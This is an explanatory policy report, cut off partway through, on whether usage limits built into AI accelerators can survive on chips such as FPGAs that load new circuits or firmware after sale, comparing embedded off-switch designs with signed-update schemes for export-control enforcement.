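# Can on-chip usage limits hold on AI chips that can be reprogrammed after sale?

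## Reprogrammable chips and on-chip usage limits

An on-chip usage limit is a mechanism inside a computer chip that caps, meters or blocks the chip's computing unless a condition holds, such as the chip having a valid permission from a regulator or operations left in its budget. Policy researchers have proposed such limits for AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Usage limits are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, the policy literature's term for any governance function inside AI hardware, including functions that only report what a chip has computed or where it is.

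Much of the appeal of on-chip usage limits is that they would stay with a chip after it is sold, when export controls are weak. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have had no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after it ships. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

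An on-chip usage limit would be in the hands of the people it is supposed to restrain, and chips can change after sale. Modern accelerators run firmware (low-level code on the chip's own small processors), which the manufacturer can usually update. One class of chip, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), can be loaded with a whole new circuit. Whether a usage limit survives on such hardware depends on which part of the chip contains the limit and who controls what the chip loads.

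### How an FPGA works

An FPGA leaves the factory without a fixed function. A file loaded later determines which circuit it implements, and another file can replace that circuit. In Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI*, computer engineer Aman Arora compares an FPGA to a "giant breadboard", the board on which students plug electronic components together, shrunk onto a chip.

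Most of the chip consists of small, identical logic cells. The core of each cell is a lookup table. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) briefly explains how these tables work. A logical function of *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations, so a memory of 2ⁿ bits can hold the output for each. A two-input table needs four bits, one each for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Storing 0, 0, 0, 1 makes the cell act as an AND gate, and storing 0, 1, 1, 0 makes the same transistors act as an exclusive-OR. A six-input table holds 64 bits and can implement any of 2⁶⁴ functions. Next to the table is a flip-flop, which holds one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Flip-flops give a circuit the memory it needs to count.

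Logic cells are an inefficient way to multiply large numbers, so manufacturers add specialised blocks. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026), a survey, lists dedicated units for multiplying and accumulating (DSP blocks), on-chip memory that keeps a model's weights close to the computation, and a programmable network of wires connecting them. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2020), designers hard-wire the arithmetic and memory blocks because this saves logic cells and allows faster clocks. So even an FPGA contains a good deal of fixed logic, meaning circuitry that no later configuration file can alter. This includes the multipliers that a neural network relies on, though what feeds them and what happens to their results can still be changed.

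None of this does anything useful until a configuration arrives. The configuration, or bitstream, is a long string of bits in which each bit controls some small piece of the chip, either a routing choice or an entry in a lookup table, according to *ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on customising this kind of fabric. ("Fabric" is the engineers' word for the programmable cells and wiring taken together.)

### One load, from power-on

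AMD's *UltraScale Architecture Configuration* (2023), the manual for a widely used family of reprogrammable chips, divides the loading of a configuration into eight steps. The chip stores its configuration in latches that lose their contents without power, so it has to go through all eight steps every time it powers on.

When the supply voltages arrive, the chip clears its configuration memory, keeping most of its pins inactive while it does so. It then reads three "mode" pins, whose voltages indicate how the configuration file will arrive. The chip may fetch the file from flash memory on the same board, or an outside processor may send it. Next, the chip waits for a fixed 32-bit pattern, the synchronisation word, which marks the start of real data. If an identifier in the file does not match the chip model, the load fails. Otherwise the configuration data follow, and the chip calculates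 a checksum as they arrive. It aborts if the result differs from the value in the file. After a start-up sequence, the new circuit runs.

The two checks during loading, on the model identifier and the checksum, catch accidents in which the file is for the wrong chip or was corrupted on its way in. They don't verify who wrote the file or what the circuit does. An owner who cares about authorship can use an encrypted bitstream, which replaces the checksum with a cryptographic check. Without encryption, the chip accepts any well-formed file for its model.

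AMD also states that its FPGAs accept new configurations in place, on demand, "an unlimited number of times". Reconfiguring them doesn't require cutting the power. AMD's current *UltraScale Architecture Configuration User Guide* (2025) describes a pin that restarts configuration when its voltage briefly drops. A usage limit that exists only in the loaded circuit therefore lasts only as long as that circuit does, and each new load begins by wiping the configuration memory.

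Partial reconfiguration replaces one region of the circuit while the rest keeps running. The designer divides the chip into a static part and one or more reconfigurable partitions. AMD's *Vivado Design Suite User Guide* (2023) explains that the design software then produces a full bitstream for the whole chip and a smaller, partial bitstream for each module that may occupy a partition. Dynamic Function eXchange is the trade name for this technique at Xilinx, the FPGA maker that AMD bought. AMD-Xilinx's *Dynamic Function eXchange (DFX)* gives an example with two partitions and four modules for each, which makes eight partial bitstreams and sixteen possible combinations. The circuit already running on an FPGA can trigger the swap itself, through internal connections to the loading logic. AMD supports all this on most of its recent families. It is an ordinary convenience for engineers, but it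 makes the chip's contents at a given moment harder to determine.

### Changing the program and changing the circuit

Much of the disagreement about usage limits depends on the difference between loading a new program onto a chip and loading a new circuit. A GPU fetches, decodes and executes each instruction in turn, and its owner can run any program on it without changing the wiring. With an FPGA, Arora says, "there is no instruction decode, no instruction fetch happening". Instead, the data flow through a circuit designed for that one task.

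A usage limit can consist of a counter that adds one for every multiplication and a gate that halts the chip when the count reaches a set total. If both are built into the silicon of a GPU, no program can remove them, because a program only decides which multiplications take place. An FPGA's circuit depends on a configuration file, so if the counter and gate are part of that file, the owner can load a different one whose circuit may lack the counter.

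The usual terms obscure this. AMD calls the bitstream "the program" of an FPGA, a fair analogy for an engineer getting a product to work but a poor one for a regulator.

Replacing an accelerator's firmware does not change its circuits, but firmware typically manages things like clock speeds and access to the chip's internal counters. New firmware cannot delete a counter from the silicon, though it may well be able to change how the chip responds to the counter's reading.

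### What can change after sale

Chips differ in how much a later file can alter, and they fall roughly on a scale.

| Chip | What can change after sale | What stays as manufactured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-function chip | Only the data it works on | The whole circuit |
| GPU with updatable firmware | The owner's programs; firmware, usually with the manufacturer's signature | The circuit, including arithmetic units, counters and built-in keys |
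| Chip mixing processors with programmable fabric | Programs, firmware, and whatever circuit occupies the fabric | The processors, the other hard-wired blocks, and the loading logic |
| Full FPGA | Almost the entire working circuit | Arithmetic and memory blocks, and the loading logic |

Almost no AI chips belong in the top row. Even accelerators that do little besides matrix arithmetic have to run changing models, so they accept programs, and they generally have firmware too. The second row includes GPUs such as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that much of the policy literature uses as its reference case. The third row includes products like AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ family, which put an Arm-based processor system on the same chip as programmable logic.

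The order of the last two rows is a little arbitrary, because the fabric in a mixed chip is as reprogrammable as the fabric in a full FPGA. The two chips differ in how much of their work the fabric does, and in whether they also have a hard-wired processor that could monitor what the fabric loads.

### Signatures, roots of trust and attestation

Proposals for usage limits rely on a few cryptographic tools. A digital signature is a code that a file's author computes from the file with a secret "private" key. Anyone with the matching "public" key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A chip with Secure Boot verifies its firmware this way at start-up, and a chip with rollback protection also refuses older firmware versions.

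The root of trust is the small part of a chip, with its built-in keys, that all the other checks depend on, so if it fails, they fail too.

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed report of which firmware or configuration it has loaded. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The chip generates its own key pair and shares the public key. It collects measurements, for example of the firmware it is running, and signs them with the private key. An outside party uses the public key to confirm that the report came from that chip.

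The H100 already has all of these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which Nvidia fuses keys onto the GPU at manufacture, the chip verifies signed firmware at start-up, and it issues attestation reports that a protected area of the host computer's processor verifies. But Nvidia built these features to protect customers' data and code from others, whereas a usage limit treats the customer as the adversary. O'Gara and colleagues regard this as a different threat model, under which designers have to test the existing components again.

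### The proposed limits

In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licensing scheme has a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that acts when the licence runs out. Most other proposals recombine these parts or attach them to something different. The main ones are:

- Offline licensing. The chip works at full speed only while it holds a signed licence, good for a period or for a quantity of work, and then stops or slows until a new licence arrives.
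- Metering, also known as compute accounting. The chip counts its own activity and signs the totals, so that a developer can prove to a regulator how much computing a training run used.
- Operation caps. The chip halts once its count of arithmetic operations reaches a preset total.
- Fixed sets of chips. Each chip exchanges data at high speed only with the other members of a group that the manufacturer or regulator settled in advance, which makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster.
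- Adjustable caps on linking. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and talks to no more than a certain number of them, and only a trusted authority can change the number.
- Embedded off-switches. Thousands of tiny security blocks, spread across the chip, each control a piece of essential logic and shut it down unless they receive periodic authorisation.
- Region locks. The chip stops working if nobody can verify its location.
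- Graduated throttling. A trusted signal makes the chip slower by degrees while it is running.

Metering and location checks limit usage only when their results trigger a consequence. Offline licensing is the most developed proposal in the literature. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence, signed by the issuer, that contains the amount of work it permits, the identity of the one chip it is for, and a serial number. The serial number rises with each new licence, so a chip can reject old ones.

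The unit for measuring usage is not settled. Candidates include elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations, clock cycles and the volume of data that moves to and from memory. James Petrie, who has designed one such scheme, favours clock cycles because they are easy to track and a decent proxy for the arithmetic of training. The penalty is not settled either. According to Ansari, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance in the RAND version. CNAS says that offline licensing does not imply the power to switch a chip off at will. The licence already on the chip runs down predictably, and its holder then needs another.

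Ansari cites an idea for limiting how chips are linked, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment. It would keep traffic between chips below one gigabyte per second outside an authorised group. He doubts it would work for long, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections.

### Where a limit could sit

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare putting a governance function in the accelerator's own hardware, in hardware added later, in firmware, and in ordinary software. They think building it into the accelerator would be the most secure option, but estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would matter for frontier AI for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Firmware could be ready much sooner, but it would have to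 rely on whatever protection the chip already has. They sketch a version that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running.

The issuer's public key and the chip's identity need to be in memory that nobody can rewrite, which means fixed logic. The check on the licence could be in fixed logic or in firmware. Petrie's off-switch design builds the check into the silicon thousands of times, in blocks of about 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100, so they take up little space. Ansari thinks the harder problem is that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A rival design puts the checks in one guarantee processor inside a protective enclosure. The enclosure may be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see that someone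 opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that it disables the device when someone opens it.

Some of the hardware needed to meter usage already exists. The H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, among other things. These counters are fixed circuits, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them. Ansari rates reusing them as the cheapest way to meter usage and the weakest against a determined opponent.

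Throttling has received the most concrete recent engineering work. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran the core computations of language models. Cutting the capacity of the shared L2 cache to an eighth slowed the phase in which a model reads its prompt by up to 80%, but barely affected the phase in which it writes its answer. Lengthening the cache's delay did the reverse, cutting performance in the writing phase by 80%. The added hardware needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which is negligible on a GPU. These results come from a simulator, and the paper leaves open who or what should trigger the slowdown.

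Their threat model assumes that an adversary may control the software and may even have the chip on a lab bench, but cannot alter the on-chip hardware, and that no software interface reaches the throttle. That is at least a reasonable starting point for a GPU, but on an FPGA it holds only for the hard-wired blocks. Most of these proposals are written with GPUs in mind, and refer to instructions, GPU caches and Nvidia's chip-to-chip links. On an FPGA, the configuration determines what counts as an operation, so it isn't obvious what a built-in meter should count.

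Programmable fabric could hold a meter, a licence check and a throttle, and these would work as well as the same parts in fixed logic for as long as the configuration containing them stayed loaded. The limits would be no stronger than the fixed logic that decides which configurations may load, the keys it accepts, and the people who hold the signing keys. The same is true of limits in firmware.

### What exists in late 2026

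The limits listed above are proposals, and the public record shows none of them in use for governance on AI accelerators as of late 2026. In December 2024, CNAS wrote that no widely deployed technical solution could stop an unauthorised person from using an AI chip after export. In an April 2026 review, Ansari wrote that on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research and development, citing an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. He also wrote that chips with enforced restrictions on linking do not exist, and he classed them as speculative. For metering, he repeated an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that the chips would take four more years to spread. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani likewise treated enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

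Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power draw from outside, but this kind of device monitors a chip without limiting its use.

Location verification has the most political momentum, but it is also still pending. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) whose page is dated September 2026, calls it a "key proposal" for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced AI chips, was still before Congress in mid-November. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately called its measures feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing from the company in writing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association,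 to which Nvidia belongs, had described the measures in March as "potentially infeasible". Even if the bill passes, reporting a chip's location does not by itself stop the chip from running.

The nearest thing to a working usage limit is a commercial system, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with locked functions. But a customer who defeats the lock saves only roughly the price of the feature, so customers test it much less severely than a government or a smuggler would.

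## The view that limits must be built into fixed silicon

On the strictest view, a usage limit binds a buyer only if it consists of circuitry that nobody can rewrite. The argument is that an owner can keep a chip for years, offline and away from inspectors, and try anything on it unobserved. If the manufacturer can change the limit after sale, the chip needs a way to distinguish the manufacturer's changes from the owner's, and the limit is only as reliable as that check.

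A modified configuration file that works on one chip will generally work on every chip of that model and can be copied for free, whereas someone who physically alters one chip has to start again on the next. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, gave priority to stopping attacks that could be applied cheaply to thousands of chips. By that standard, a limit inside an FPGA's configuration file is very weak, because FPGAs are designed to load new files.

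Petrie earlier proposed putting the limit in firmware, mainly because a firmware update could reach chips within about a year. But a firmware limit relies on several safeguards, and if one fails, nothing else enforces the limit. A start-up check must keep out unauthorised firmware, and the manufacturer's signing key must never leak. If the manufacturer signs a flawed release, chips that haven't been updated past it can keep running it indefinitely. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) treats firmware as a near-term measure and worries that a capable attacker with physical access to the chip would target these single points of failure.

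### Thousands of switches

Petrie's alternative is the embedded off-switch, which repeats the check in thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. CNAS (2024) had earlier sketched a single hardened security module for each data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip unless its firmware and any required licence were valid and up to date. In Petrie's design, each block decides independently about its own piece of logic, with no central module. That logic might do some of the chip's addition, or switch data left or right depending on the address.

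Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once but defenders must succeed every time. His reason is that an attacker would have to get round the blocks one by one without damaging the logic next to them. He says in one passage that the attacker must circumvent every block and in another that the attacker must circumvent the majority, and he gives no measurement that would settle which is right.

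Each block works as a dead man's switch and stays on only while it keeps receiving approval. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, has no internet connection and may be behind shielding.

When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic the block controls does not run. The block generates a random 128-bit number using a tiny circuit whose timing varies unpredictably (one published version needs only 70 transistors). The chip collects these numbers from its blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever authorises usage, perhaps a national regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser sends back a signed licence valid only for that number. If the signature is genuine, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation then subtracts one, and the block halts its logic when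 the allowance reaches zero.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. All the blocks can share one public key, so a licence for one block would also work on any other block that generated the same number. With ten thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches the number in any of those licences at roughly one in 10²⁵.

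The public key is wired into the circuit in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents the factory sets when it prints the chip. Manufacturers can also write keys into one-time fuses after printing, as Nvidia does for the H100's root of trust. Petrie prefers wiring the key in because it leaves less room for someone to write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. A public key isn't secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. The blocks' security also doesn't depend on anything outside them, so an ordinary microcontroller on the chip, running ordinary firmware, could carry the numbers out and the licences back.

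### One block over a day

Suppose a block performs a billion operations a second when it is busy, or 3.6 trillion an hour, and each licence adds 50 trillion. (These figures are illustrative, not Petrie's.)

| Time | Event | Allowance left (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The chip powers on | 0 |
| 08:05 | The first licence arrives | 50 |
| 18:05 | The block has worked for ten hours | 14 |
| 20:05 | The block has sat idle for two hours | 14 |
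| 23:58 | The block has worked again, with no new licence | 0, and the block halts |

The idle hours did not use up any of the allowance because the block counts operations, not time. If a second licence had arrived at 20:05, the allowance would have risen to 64 trillion operations and the block could have worked until the next afternoon. A power cut at any point would have reset the allowance to zero.

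The size of a licence also determines how quickly an authoriser can stop a chip. With these numbers, a chip that receives its last licence when its allowance is empty can work for about 14 more hours. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate owners, but such licences also give a smuggler days of use after the authoriser cuts them off. The sample licence in his firmware paper, for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, would last more than eleven days at a billion cycles a second.

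Each of the other blocks goes through the same routine with its own number and licence. For ten thousand blocks, the 128-bit numbers total 160 kilobytes per round. Petrie's own figure of about 10 kilobytes implies fewer than a thousand blocks. Either amount is small, but Petrie expects that operators of data centres with no outside connection may object to sending out any random-looking data.

### What the blocks cost

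The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. He rounds this up to 40,000 to estimate that ten thousand blocks would use half a percent of an H100's transistors.

This is a share of the transistors, which matches the share of the chip's area only if the blocks pack as densely as everything else. Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 "appears tight", because a block that has to withstand physical attack needs extra protective circuitry. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that this protection takes up area, power and design effort. But even if it made each block five times larger, ten thousand blocks would still take only 2.5% of the transistors.

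Placing the blocks may be a bigger problem than their overhead. Signals on a chip have to arrive within a clock cycle, and an extra circuit in the path can make them late. Petrie would put the blocks on paths where signals have time to spare, but concedes that thousands of them could complicate the physical design.

He aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and doesn't claim that the result would be unbreakable. The main adversary he considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of around a billion dollars. He treats a government openly working on chips in its possession as the "ambitious" case. Ansari's analysis supports him on scale, because Ansari thinks even a state with specialised laboratories could not plausibly alter thousands of chips individually. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states. As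 of Ansari's review, however, nobody had tested the blocks against physical attack.

### What nobody can change later

If a usage limit is built into fixed silicon, neither the buyer nor the regulator can change it after sale. This matters most for the public key that the chip uses to check licences. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, and every chip with the matching public key in its wiring would keep accepting them. In Petrie's firmware scheme, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could at least ship a new key. The embedded design therefore still has a single point of failure, in the authoriser's key store instead of on the chip.

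Petrie would make key theft harder by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. Batch keys would be awkward to store in mask ROM, though, because each new key would presumably require a change to the masks, the stencils that print the circuit. He also wants encrypted backups of the private key in several places, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop for good.

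The cryptography could also become obsolete, and Ansari notes that when this happens to a method built into hardware, the only remedy is to replace the hardware. A large quantum computer might eventually break the signature scheme in Petrie's main design. Since nobody could patch the blocks, he would put several kinds on each chip. Some would use signatures that should resist quantum computers, some would use shared secret keys, and some would use no cryptography and compare the licence with a large store of secret bits. This helps as long as the surviving kinds are enough to stop the chip. The kind without cryptography is the weakest. Petrie estimates that after five years in service, such a block would resist guessing for about a year.

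A rule fixed in silicon can also become outdated. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want chips to enforce caps on total operations, but concede that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, so they suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. A chip with the cap built into its wiring could not follow those revisions. Petrie's design largely avoids this problem because the licence sets the amount, which the authoriser can raise or lower each day. But the kind of rule is still fixed, since the chip counts operations and halts at zero. He suggests that later versions could license only particular models or keep a signed log of what the chip computed, but chips already sold would gain neither feature. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal makes the rules updatable, which gives up some of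 the permanence of fixed silicon.

Ma and Forzani also put their throttle in fixed hardware, but they object to switching a chip off entirely because that also stops harmless work on the same system. They think a full shutdown suits only a threat that is both certain and severe. In their simulations, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles of a graded cut, less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second. So a limit in fixed silicon can be gradual, as long as its range of settings is chosen before manufacture.

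Mistakes are harder to deal with. Petrie accepts that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate users, and relies on the same testing that chip designers apply to other bought-in circuits. NVIDIA is much more worried about this risk. Reber writes in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," and points out that the company's GPUs are also in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Reber is mainly attacking controls that disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. Petrie's switch is not hidden, since the owner has to fetch the licences, and he intends it for AI accelerators. But he needs the leading chip designers to build it, and NVIDIA, the largest of them, publicly opposes the idea.

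### How long replacement would take

Limits built into fixed silicon can't be added to chips that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that displacing those chips at the frontier would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest. That includes an initial one to four years of redesign, a figure they call a rough guess.

The second part, 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Epoch found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If all the growth comes from the new generation, the chips that were already in use make up 1/2.3ᵗ of the total after *t* years, or 43% after one year and 19% after two. The formula fits the last full changeover in Epoch's data rather well. Nvidia's Hopper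 generation, which includes the H100, entered the data at the start of 2023. Seven quarters later, older chips made up 23% of the total, both by the formula and in Epoch's figures. By the same formula, the older chips fall to between a tenth and a twenty-fifth of the total after 2.7 to 3.9 years.

Growth has since been a little faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity across all makers grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the older chips would reach the same shares in about 2.4 to 3.4 years, making the whole estimate 3.4 to 7.4 years. Petrie and Aarne warned that a slowdown would lengthen the estimate.

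These shares can mislead because most old chips keep running. Nvidia's Ampere generation fell from 87% of the company's installed computing power in late 2022 to 21% two years later, even though the total amount of Ampere computing power was slightly higher by then. The argument for ignoring old chips is that frontier developers will need far more computing power than those chips can supply. That is plausible for the very largest training runs, but less so for anyone who wants last year's capabilities, which take less computing power to reach as algorithms improve. None of the world's AI chips has an embedded off-switch, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put their total computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

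The delay also matters because the plan relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which lets governments insist on the change. Ansari estimates that this concentration could last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If a manufacturer began at the start of 2027, it would finish between late 2030 and late 2034 on Petrie and Aarne's estimates. A fast programme would finish before even the pessimistic date, but a slow one would miss it by more than two years.

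### Gating every path

The design works only if no useful computation can avoid the blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's physical layout to ensure that several blocks gate every path that computes or moves data. He also wants auditors to take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips, in case someone altered the design during manufacturing. To trust the switch, outsiders would need to investigate the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys in detail.

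An audit like this would be difficult on a chip with tens of billions of transistors whose layout is a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne think that spreading governance hardware deep through an accelerator makes that hardware harder to disable physically, but also harder to audit externally and to move to other types of accelerator. They suggest confining governance hardware to dedicated blocks with a published design. Outsiders could then check what a block does, but they would still need the full layout to check that nothing bypasses it. The audit would also have to be repeated for each new chip design.

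The audit depends on the data paths existing when the chip leaves the factory and staying the same afterwards. This is true of a GPU, but on an FPGA the configuration file creates most of the data paths after sale. Neither Petrie's paper nor Ansari's assessment of it discusses FPGAs or any other programmable fabric, and no published reply appears to address the question.

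## The view that signed updates are enough

The main alternative is to put the usage limit in firmware, or another part of the chip that can be updated, and have the chip load only files signed by a trusted party. The part that nobody can change is then much smaller than the limit itself. It consists of some start-up code, a record of whose signatures count, and a version number that can only go up. The manufacturer can still fix a bug in the limit, replace a regulator's stolen key, or update the limit when the rules change.

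Many devices already work this way. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) mentions the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms block unauthorised apps, and Google, which remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The iPhone is the better precedent because its checks restrict the device's owner, whereas Google is protecting its own chips.

### How a GPU checks its firmware

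Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists rollback protection and key revocation alongside the start-up check on firmware. Petrie found the public documentation on AI chips' security features quite limited, but the general procedure, known as secure boot, is standard:

1. **Hash.** The chip runs the whole firmware file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number.
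2. **Signature.** The chip uses the manufacturer's public key to test whether the signature that came with the file fits the hash it has just calculated.
3. **Key.** Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a file, so the chip also has to check whose key it is using. It compares the public key with a reference in fixed logic, often a hash of the key in one-time fuses.
4. **Version.** The chip compares the file's version number with a minimum, also in fuses. An old release still has a genuine signature, so without this step an owner could return to firmware from before the limit existed.
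5. **Refusal.** If any of the checks fails, the firmware does not run.

Suppose version 7 of some firmware is the first to contain a usage limit, and the minimum version is now 7. Version 6 passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. If someone removes the limit from a copy of version 7, the copy's hash changes and it fails the signature check. If the owner signs that copy with a new key, the signature is valid but the key doesn't match the reference.

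The minimum firmware version cannot go down, because nobody can restore a blown fuse, but somebody has to raise it. Petrie wants factories to raise it on new chips, and owners to raise it on older chips when they install the new firmware. The manufacturer or regulator would then want proof, ideally an attestation report that includes the minimum version. If an owner never installs version 7, version 6 keeps working on that chip. Petrie's remedies are legal and commercial. A government could compel the update, or owners who skipped it could lose their warranty or their favourable treatment in future export decisions. These would work on a large cloud company, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose and doesn't apply for export approval.

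### How an FPGA checks its configuration

AMD's Versal chips, which combine processors with programmable fabric, go through much the same steps. According to AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC Technical Reference Manual* (2026), dedicated circuits first clear the chip's control registers and put its test connections into a known secure state. They then hash the BootROM, start-up code that nobody can change, and compare the result with a reference copy on the chip. The BootROM loads a small program called the platform loader and manager (PLM), which loads the remaining files, including the fabric's configuration.

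The signature check works as it does on a GPU. AMD's *Versal ACAP System Software Developers Guide* (2021) explains that the chip has fuses for the hashes of three primary public keys. Storing a hash takes far fewer fuses than storing a whole key, which can be 4,096 bits long. The primary keys authenticate secondary keys, which sign the files.

An owner can make a chip reject old files by revoking the secondary key that signed them and signing the next release with a new one. AMD allows 255 of these revocations on each chip. Each chip has only three primary keys. The owner can revoke two of them, but a chip with all three revoked can no longer start. A company that builds a product around a Versal chip can also add a version check in software, as wolfSSL's *Secure Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* describes.

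Altera, the other large FPGA maker, was an Intel division for some years, so Intel's name is on its older manuals. Its recent chips contain a dedicated security processor, the Secure Device Manager (SDM), which controls all loading. Altera's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) calls it the chip's root of trust. The SDM starts from read-only code and then runs firmware, signed by Altera, that checks both full and partial configurations.

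An Altera chip may check two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. According to Intel's security guide for the older Stratix 10 family, the chip always authenticates the vendor's firmware but doesn't require authentication for the owner's configuration. The owner can switch that check on by programming the hash of a public key into fuses, and Altera warns that nobody can switch it off afterwards. To block old files, the owner cancels the key that signed them or raises a version counter. Intel (2023) documents four such counters on the Agilex 7 family, each running from 0 to 63.

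| | GPU firmware (Nvidia H100) | FPGA configuration (AMD Versal) | FPGA configuration (Altera, with SDM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the file | The vendor | The owner or system builder | The owner or system builder |
| Who decides whether the check is on | The vendor | Whoever programs the fuses | Whoever programs the fuses |
| How old files stop working | The minimum version goes up | The owner revokes the signing key | The owner cancels the signing key or raises a counter |

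The cryptography on an FPGA is no weaker than on a GPU, but much more of it is optional. AMD's *Bootgen User Guide* (2025), the manual for the tool that packages files for these chips, lists an ordinary boot mode with no authentication at all. If the BootROM's hash doesn't match, a Versal chip by default records the error and continues until the PLM can handle it, though the owner can program fuses that make the chip stop and lock itself instead. These are reasonable choices to offer a customer who wants to protect a product, but a usage limit requires a check that the customer can't leave off.

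### CNAS's security module

The security module that CNAS proposed on 8 January 2024 would let a chip run only with up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules required one, a current licence. Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to an older release but doesn't make the owner install a newer one. Under the CNAS design, if someone found a flaw in the firmware, users "would have no choice but to update". However, a chip with no internet connection can't detect that a newer release exists, so the licence would presumably have to carry that information, for instance as a minimum version that the chip must have before the licence works. An owner could then ignore a patch only until the current licence ran out.

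Existing chips have only some of the necessary parts. CNAS concedes that the commercial versions generally aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend a great deal and don't care whether they are discovered.

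CNAS would match the hardware to the setting. Firmware updates with an early form of licence could come first, as an extra precaution for exports that would go ahead anyway to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be chips that reveal tampering, for use where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would work towards tamper-proof chips that need fewer inspections. CNAS therefore supports signed updates as an early measure, but doesn't claim they would be enough against a determined government. It also wanted the US government to offer a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of current AI chips.

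### RAND's offline licensing

RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, ten days after the CNAS report. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, its subtitle refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" from the US controls on advanced chips. The idea is that a chip that limits its own use might be safe to sell to customers who otherwise couldn't buy it.

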